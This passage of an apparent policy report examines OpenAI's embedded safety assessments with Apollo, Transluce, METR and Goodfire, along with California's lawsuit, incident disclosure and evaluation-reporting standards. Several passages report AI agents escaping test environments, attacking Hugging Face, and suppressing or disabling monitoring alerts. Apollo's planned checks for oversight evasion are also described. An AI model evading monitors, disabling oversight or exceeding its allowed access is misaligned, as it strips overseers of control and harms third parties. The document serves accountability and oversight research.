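Suppose Apollo finds that OpenAI's monitor misses 30% of a model's attempts to evade oversight. Under the redaction clause, OpenAI can't remove that conclusion just because it looks bad. It can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence behind it, which might include the transcripts or the way Apollo counted attempts. Apollo could then tell readers that OpenAI had removed evidence and how much this weakened the case for the conclusion.

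This is much better than the invented contract under which a retained auditor's 7% was left out of the published report, because readers would know that something was missing. They still couldn't check the finding, and they would have to trust Apollo instead of OpenAI. The protection is also weaker when evidence is both confidential and embarrassing, as much of the material inside an AI company must be. OpenAI would then have a legitimate reason for a redaction it also wanted.

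Under the second clause, Apollo can publish information from conversations only if it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. Suppose an engineer says that her team switched off a monitor for two days during training. If Apollo finds the gap in the monitoring records, it can report the gap. If the records for those days fall outside the agreed period, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm what the engineer said. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report that and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but it can't repeat her claim.

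This rule is reasonable. An engineer can misremember, or may not know that a colleague switched on a replacement monitor. The public can also hold the company responsible for a formal statement, but not for a remark over lunch.

The arrangement mainly hurts employees who want to report a problem, because they can't easily do so through Apollo without OpenAI knowing. To get an attestation, Apollo has to show OpenAI the claim, and if OpenAI has approved only a few people to discuss monitoring, it can easily guess who made the claim. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, its staff must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which carried NPR's reporting.

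OpenAI has legal reasons to be careful about what assessors write down. ITPro reports that California sued the company that same week, alleging that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". An assessor's findings could become evidence in such a case. Charnock and colleagues cite a federal court that made the bank Capital One hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. Redacting the public version of a report wouldn't necessarily keep the full version out of court. A developer worried about lawsuits may therefore prefer that an assessor never sees the evidence.

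### Critics and OpenAI's reply

Critics objected mainly that this was not the access Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She argued that talking to staff helps evaluators find their blind spots. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Transluce likewise describes its own access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

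Without the Slack messages, assessors can miss problems they weren't looking for. They can check from documents whether a monitor works as described, but those documents might never mention an engineer's complaint in a group chat that everyone ignores the monitor's alarms. But Slack also contains trade secrets and private conversations unrelated to safety. OpenAI could have met much of the objection at less risk by opening only the channels where staff discuss the systems under assessment.

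AI companies also worry that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this risk and propose company-owned devices, limits on what leaves the building, and waiting periods before assessors can join a competitor. They point out that, with strict enough rules, an assessor could pose less risk than an employee, who may be free to join a competitor immediately. OpenAI's protocols already provide for a secure site and waiting periods, so secrecy alone doesn't justify such short lists of interviewees.

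OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can seek statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said OpenAI was sharing some of its most sensitive tools and models.

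The lack of standards explains why OpenAI began with pilots, but not why Altman promised more than they provide. Zvi observes that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. He still welcomes the agreements and thinks they could be a step towards fuller access. His most important criticism is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was Amodei's stated reason for embedding evaluators.

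After Altman's pledge and before the November announcement, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees. According to Zvi, all three had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside evaluators. Zvi writes that the ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. He takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified.

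Korbak now calls "employee-like access" an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wants to abandon quietly. Another of the three, Mikita Balesni, says that outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week, and that none of his colleagues could explain why this was necessary after Altman's pledge. Both have reason to resent OpenAI, but they saw these negotiations from the inside, and the published terms support their complaint about access.

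An employee whom OpenAI approves for an interview now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute over what they shared with outsiders, and may well say less than the rules allow. The dismissals don't show that OpenAI punished anyone for candour, since a company can have good grounds to dismiss someone who breaks confidentiality rules.

### Four questions for the four assessors

OpenAI chose all four assessors and agreed the scope of each assessment with them. Transluce receives no fee, and METR's general policy is not to accept one, but both still depend on OpenAI for their next assessment. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader access and information on how test results affect decisions to release models, though they haven't settled the details. Transluce will therefore be writing its first report at about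 the time it needs OpenAI's agreement to the second assessment, which creates much the same pressure as repeat business does for a paid auditor.

No agreement supplies a pass mark. Transluce will judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests, METR will look for misbehaviour in a training run, and Goodfire will help to debug models. Apollo comes closest, because it will assess four definite claims:

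- Training didn't give models an incentive to subvert oversight.
- Strong tests don't provoke them to do so.
- They haven't attempted it during internal use.
- Their reasoning would reveal it if they did.

A single confirmed attempt would disprove the third claim. To support it, Apollo would have to decide how many transcripts to search. If it read 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts and found no attempts, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 transcripts contain one. If OpenAI's agents complete a million tasks a month, that would still allow for nearly 1,000 attempts a month. The standard should set what rate is acceptable before Apollo starts reading.

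Embedding helps assessors most by giving them access to more evidence. METR will sample checkpoints and transcripts from an unreleased training run, which an outside tester can't do. Transluce can run its own tests alongside OpenAI's, which should expose a test that a deceptive model passes too easily. But OpenAI selects the run for METR, so even an honest assessment could miss the most worrying behaviour if it occurred in a different run. OpenAI also limits Apollo to agreed claims, models and periods. It can withhold information from Apollo because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, though not merely because the information is unfavourable.

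EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's pilot, and that researchers at Nightingale doubted Apollo could reach a definitive finding. The article may only be describing the limits that Apollo had disclosed in November. Apollo has kept the right to list the questions it couldn't assess.

OpenAI told NPR that all four assessors may release their findings once it has redacted confidential information. But Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. This is the most damaging restriction, because people outside the company can't test those models. Transluce could find that an internal model regularly deceives its users and be unable to tell the public. It would report this to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report.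 The committee could press the company to act, but it is part of OpenAI's own governance and can't replace public scrutiny.

### How far the terms fall short of the recommendations

In September 2026 Charnock and colleagues recommended that embedded assessments run continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes. A developer changes its models and internal tools so often that a clean result can soon be out of date, as the review of OpenAI's monitoring showed. Charnock and colleagues accept periodic reviews of flexible length as a temporary measure. Transluce's six-week assessment and Apollo's four-month one count as periodic reviews only if further assessments follow.

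Continuous assessment would require many staff. If METR kept three employees inside each of five developers, it would need 15, out of a full-time staff of fewer than 50. Charnock and colleagues concede that evaluators might have to give up other research and testing. OpenAI spreads the work across several assessors, but each covers a separate subject, so a problem that falls between subjects may go unassessed.

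The paper also calls for detailed public reports at least every quarter. Two reports from Apollo's four-month pilot would come close to that pace while the pilot lasts. Transluce plans one report on its six weeks. Charnock and colleagues want each report to include the supporting evidence and any recommendations the developer hasn't yet carried out. They also want the developer to publish a response, with a plan for the recommendations it accepts. Otherwise, a developer could acknowledge a critical report without acting on it.

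The agreements come closest to the paper's recommendations on editorial control, which are that the evaluator should keep it and the developer should have a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information. Transluce has editorial control and can disclose whether OpenAI's restrictions significantly affected its conclusions. Apollo can do much the same. Their terms are better than the ones METR and Redwood had in the summer, which didn't let those two evaluators independently disclose redactions.

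The right to redact is broad, though. Transluce's agreement allows redaction of "other non-public information", and almost everything an embedded assessor learns is non-public. Apollo's agreement helps by banning the redaction of a finding simply because it is unfavourable, but Transluce's published terms list no equivalent.

The paper proposes that developers grant requests for more access unless they have a specific reason to refuse, and that they share that reason with the evaluator. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides. Transluce has promised to publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. That promise could discourage unreasonable refusals more than the paper's rule would, because the public will also see the refusals.

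Charnock and colleagues suggest that contracts could include an exit clause, which would let a developer withdraw before the evaluator publishes, to reassure developers who fear legal and reputational damage. This would make matters worse, because a developer could wait to see the findings and withdraw if they were bad, and the published reports would then make the industry look safer than it was. If a contract has to include an exit clause, it should at least require the evaluator to announce that the developer withdrew.

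## How the cases have been recorded and reported

Most of what the public knows about self-graded evaluations comes from people with a stake in how those evaluations are perceived. Developers publish model cards and incident reports, outside evaluators describe their own tests, campaigners track broken promises, reporters obtain leaks, and state attorneys general demand documents. Nobody appears to keep a register of every evaluation, so a count of the known cases can't show how often self-grading fails.

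### Who keeps the record

Developers can see the most because they hold the scores, the transcripts and the minutes of their own decisions, but they can't report what they haven't noticed. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face that July. The California Attorney General's Office writes in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

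A developer also decides which of its incidents are worth reporting. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for making these decisions, in which it promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. This is a good rule, but OpenAI is the one applying it to its own incidents.

Outside evaluators see only what their agreements allow, and most hope to be invited back. Sometimes the developer also checks what they write. For example, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

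Campaigners work mainly from documents that companies have already published. The Midas Project's Watchtower dashboard logs changes to companies' safety policies and alleged violations of them. This method is good at finding contradictions. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. As Gallagher recounts, OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but conceded on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the standard in its own framework.

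OpenAI replied that the framework was ambiguous and that the safeguards against misalignment were meant only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods. On that reading, whether the safeguards applied would depend on an ability that OpenAI did not yet have a robust way to measure.

The Midas Project wants stricter rules for AI companies, and its tracker looks for changes and violations, so a company that quietly keeps a promise gets no entry. The project's staff can also make mistakes. Gallagher writes that xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with "an honesty rate of 49%, just below the threshold". xAI's limit applied to dishonesty, so a model with a 49% honesty rate could have exceeded it. She presumably means that the dishonesty rate was 49%, but anyone who copied her wording would report the opposite result.

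### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies about twice a year. For the fourth edition of its index, published in July 2026, it collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six areas. The evidence came from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in each area, each deciding how much weight to give the indicators.

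FLI averages the experts' grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means the experts agreed or some gave a B and others a D.

Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Three of the six indicators for risk assessment concern outsiders: whether anyone independent reviews the company's safety evaluations, whether outsiders test models before release, and whether the company pays people who report flaws. OpenAI led in risk assessment, partly because it worked with a wide range of external testers, although Anthropic and Google DeepMind also got a C+. FLI found that even the fuller safety frameworks sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits.

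OpenAI got the best mark for risk assessment, but FLI had stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, about five weeks before OpenAI lost control of a test and its agents attacked Hugging Face. The experts may still have graded fairly, since they were judging how broadly OpenAI tested its models. But public documents and a company's survey answers were unlikely to reveal that a test environment was insecure.

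FLI has interests of its own. Two of the 37 indicators reward companies for answering its survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that FLI organised. One of the seven experts, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The two indicators probably have little effect on the overall grades, but a company could reasonably object to losing marks for not endorsing a statement organised by the group that grades it.

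### Which cases come to light

A case usually becomes public because a company discloses it or a reporter forces the company to. When models from four developers escaped from Irregular's test environment, Anthropic and OpenAI announced their cases, while Meta and Google confirmed theirs after press reports.

When a developer discloses an incident can matter as much as whether it does. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026. The incident involved a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reportedly learned of it in August and told the government in September. If those dates are right, the delay until August points to weak monitoring, and the delay until September was a decision about disclosure. IBTimes UK gives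 only the June date, so the other two need to be checked against OpenAI's notice to the government.

Relying on disclosure can also make a careful company look worse than a secretive one. Suppose one developer has 10 incidents and discloses nine, while another has 50 and discloses five. The public will think the first has nearly twice as many problems.

The first developer may also give its opponents more evidence to use in court. California built its case partly on OpenAI's reports, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). In one of them, from October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A company's lawyers could conclude that publishing less is safer.

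### California's suit and the number 80

California has accused OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance. Part of the case is about self-grading. The state says that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, and that these assurances were misleading. No court has ruled on the claims.

A state can demand records that campaigners and reporters can't get, but it may not get them quickly. The California Attorney General's Office complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI told NPR that it had engaged constructively with the office and would continue to do so.

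The most widely repeated figure from the suit is 80, and its meaning has changed as people have repeated it.

| Who used the figure | What they wrote or said |
|---|---|
| The state, in its complaint | OpenAI admitted it had "lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing" |
| Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, quoted by Mint | The Hugging Face attack was "only one of 80 known incidents" |
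| Mint, in its own summary | "one of at least 80 reported cyber incidents" |
| IBTimes UK | Cases that OpenAI itself reported, "not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks" |

IBTimes UK's version is the most careful. An agent can escape its developer's control without attacking anyone, for instance by using a tool without permission. To interpret the number, readers would need to know what OpenAI counted as losing control, what period the count covered, and how many tests were run, since 80 cases in 10,000 tests would be far more worrying than 80 in 10 million.

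The figure is still worth taking seriously, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own failures to an investigator. NPR reports that it is higher than the number OpenAI had publicly disclosed or outside researchers had found. But the public has seen only the state's paraphrase of OpenAI's admission. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, objected that the suit singles out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Nobody can properly test this objection, because no comparable total appears to be public for Anthropic, Google or Meta.

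Some accounts contain smaller errors. Mint dates the state's subpoena to September and IBTimes UK to October. NPR reports that California wants monetary damages, but the complaint's title lists civil penalties and "other equitable relief". *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's announcement of a joint demand by 15 states, says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, but OpenAI was testing the model internally when its agents got out.

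California has conflicting interests. Bonta holds elected office, and he announced the suit under the headline *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). He had also helped to clear OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, under an agreement that required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to a newsletter's summary of a Politico report (Shopifreaks, *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). If those safeguards failed, he has a reason to show that OpenAI was at fault rather than the agreement.

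The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that investment in AI, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, helped turn California's budget deficit into a surplus. The state therefore has a financial reason to go easy on OpenAI, which makes its decision to sue somewhat more credible.

The penalties alone might not trouble OpenAI. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations against each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. The court could count many more, for example by treating every misleading statement as a violation. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

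### Three accounts of the same agreements

Accounts of OpenAI's November agreements with its four embedded assessors appear to conflict but agree on the facts. OpenAI, Mother Jones and Zvi all name the same four organisations and report that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Neither critic accuses OpenAI of misstating the terms.

The three accounts disagree mainly about the word "independent". OpenAI uses it for assessments by separate organisations. Mother Jones argues that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say over much of what the assessors examine. Zvi calls the four "independent assessors" but complains, as a separate matter, that they have much less access than Sam Altman had promised. All three could probably accept a description that left out the word "independent" and stated who chose the assessors, who set the scope and who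 can redact the reports.

Each account also leaves something out. Zvi points out that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's pledge. Mother Jones called METR's access "undefined", but the passage Zvi quotes from OpenAI's announcement specifies which records METR can sample and how freely it can work. Zvi includes more of the terms than Mother Jones does, along with long statements from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed.

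Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which is a reason to check its account closely. But its main complaint about access matches the terms the assessors published.

Trade reporters can repeat a company's wording without examining it. ITPro described the four as "independent evaluators" and reported that METR "will run two separate assessments". OpenAI had written only that it intended to conduct two assessments and that the second depended on agreeing the scope.

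### An estimate of METR's income

Failure First, a one-person research project with no revenue, estimates in an online report that 30% to 50% of METR's revenue comes from the organisations it evaluates. It bases this on "publicly disclosed contracts and grants" but doesn't name them beside the estimate.

METR's own statements contradict this. METR says that AI companies give it free computing and access but no money.

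Failure First might have counted the free computing as revenue, but the sums would have to be large. METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024. Free computing would have to be worth about $5.8 million a year to make up 30% of the combined total, and $13.6 million to make up 50%. Without a published valuation, nobody outside METR can rule this out, but it would still be a different kind of tie from the evaluation contracts that Failure First describes. As a US charity, METR files public tax returns that list donations separately from fees, so readers can check what it says about payment.

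Another reason for caution is that organisations publish little about their independence, which makes a range like 30% to 50% closer to a guess than a measurement. Failure First scored 17 organisations on whether 12 facts relevant to their independence were public, and the median organisation had disclosed two. It gave itself the highest score, five, and explained that a one-person project with no income has little to disclose.

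The mistake would lead people to the wrong remedy. Someone who believed the estimate might propose a common fund to pay METR's fees, but the fund wouldn't stop a developer from withdrawing its free computing or its invitation.

### What evaluation reports leave out

Much of this confusion would disappear if evaluators stated the basic facts in their own reports. In 2025 Leon Staufer and three colleagues proposed *Audit Cards* for this purpose. A card accompanies the results and covers six subjects:

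- who the evaluators were
- what they tested
- how they tested it
- what access, time and computing they had
- how they were chosen and paid, and any conflicts of interest
- who reviewed the work and how readers can send corrections

The evaluators should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on each subject, giving 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a full account. The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 0.35 for access and resources. They averaged 0.15 for selection, payment and conflicts of interest, which the paper groups under "integrity".

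Only three of the 20 reports scored above zero for integrity, and developers wrote all three. Those three mostly described contracts with the people who provided human scores for comparison, not with the evaluators. The seven reports by outside evaluators, including Apollo Research, METR and government institutes, all scored zero. So outside evaluators were no better than developers at explaining how they had been appointed and paid.

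These scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the testing. A government institute might have no commercial ties to report, and a badly run test could earn full marks if its evaluators described it candidly. Some evaluators have since improved. SecureBio, for example, disclosed that it had four days with GPT-6 Astra. None of the 20 reports stated what would make its results out of date, which is a serious gap because developers update their models every few months.

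Rules haven't done much to fill these gaps. Staufer and colleagues examined 21 laws, company policies and other governance documents. Eight called for reports to cover integrity, and only two called for them to cover access and resources. The third draft of the EU's code of practice required checks for conflicts of interest among outside evaluators but didn't require developers to describe those conflicts in their report to the AI Office.

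An audit card still depends on the honesty of whoever fills it in. Staufer and colleagues accept this, and note that other fields deal with false disclosures through formal scrutiny and occasional legal action.

### A minimum entry for each case

An audit card describes an evaluation, but a record of a self-grading case should also include how the case came to light and what the evidence establishes. The table below gives a minimum entry for xAI's release of Grok Code Fast 1 and for Transluce's assessment of OpenAI's alignment tests.

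| Field | xAI and Grok Code Fast 1 | Transluce and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Honour system | Retained auditor |
| Who chose the evaluator | xAI tested its own model | OpenAI |
| Standard | Dishonesty below 50% on MASK, a limit xAI set | No pass mark |
| Source of evidence | xAI's own tests | Transluce's tests, plus models, documents and staff that OpenAI approves |
| Commercial ties | xAI sells the model | No fee, but OpenAI provides computing and may agree to a second assessment |
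| Dates | Limit published in August 2025; score of 71.9% published six days later, after release | Announced in November 2026; six weeks of work from early December |
| How it became public | xAI's model card | Announcements by Transluce and OpenAI |
| What outsiders can't see | Any result labelled as the 1-in-20 test on restricted questions | Results on internal-only models, and whatever OpenAI redacts |
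| Developer's explanation | People would use the model for coding | No standards exist yet, and access should deepen |
| Conflict of interest | Yes | Yes |
| Broken procedure | Not shown for the test, but xAI didn't apply its own release limit | Not shown |
| Wrong verdict | Not shown | No verdict yet |

The last three fields don't fully capture what xAI did wrong. Critics objected mainly that it had broken a promise, which a company can do even if its test is sound and its model is harmless. An entry has to include both the standard and the score, because a reader can see the broken promise only by comparing them.

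Transluce's entry has no result because its assessment has just begun. Recorders should open entries at this stage, much as medical researchers register trials before they start. If they registered 20 assessments and later found faults in three, readers would know that the other 17 had taken place. Under the present system, readers would probably hear only about the three. The register would still miss any assessment that a developer kept secret, so developers would have to announce each one before they knew the result.
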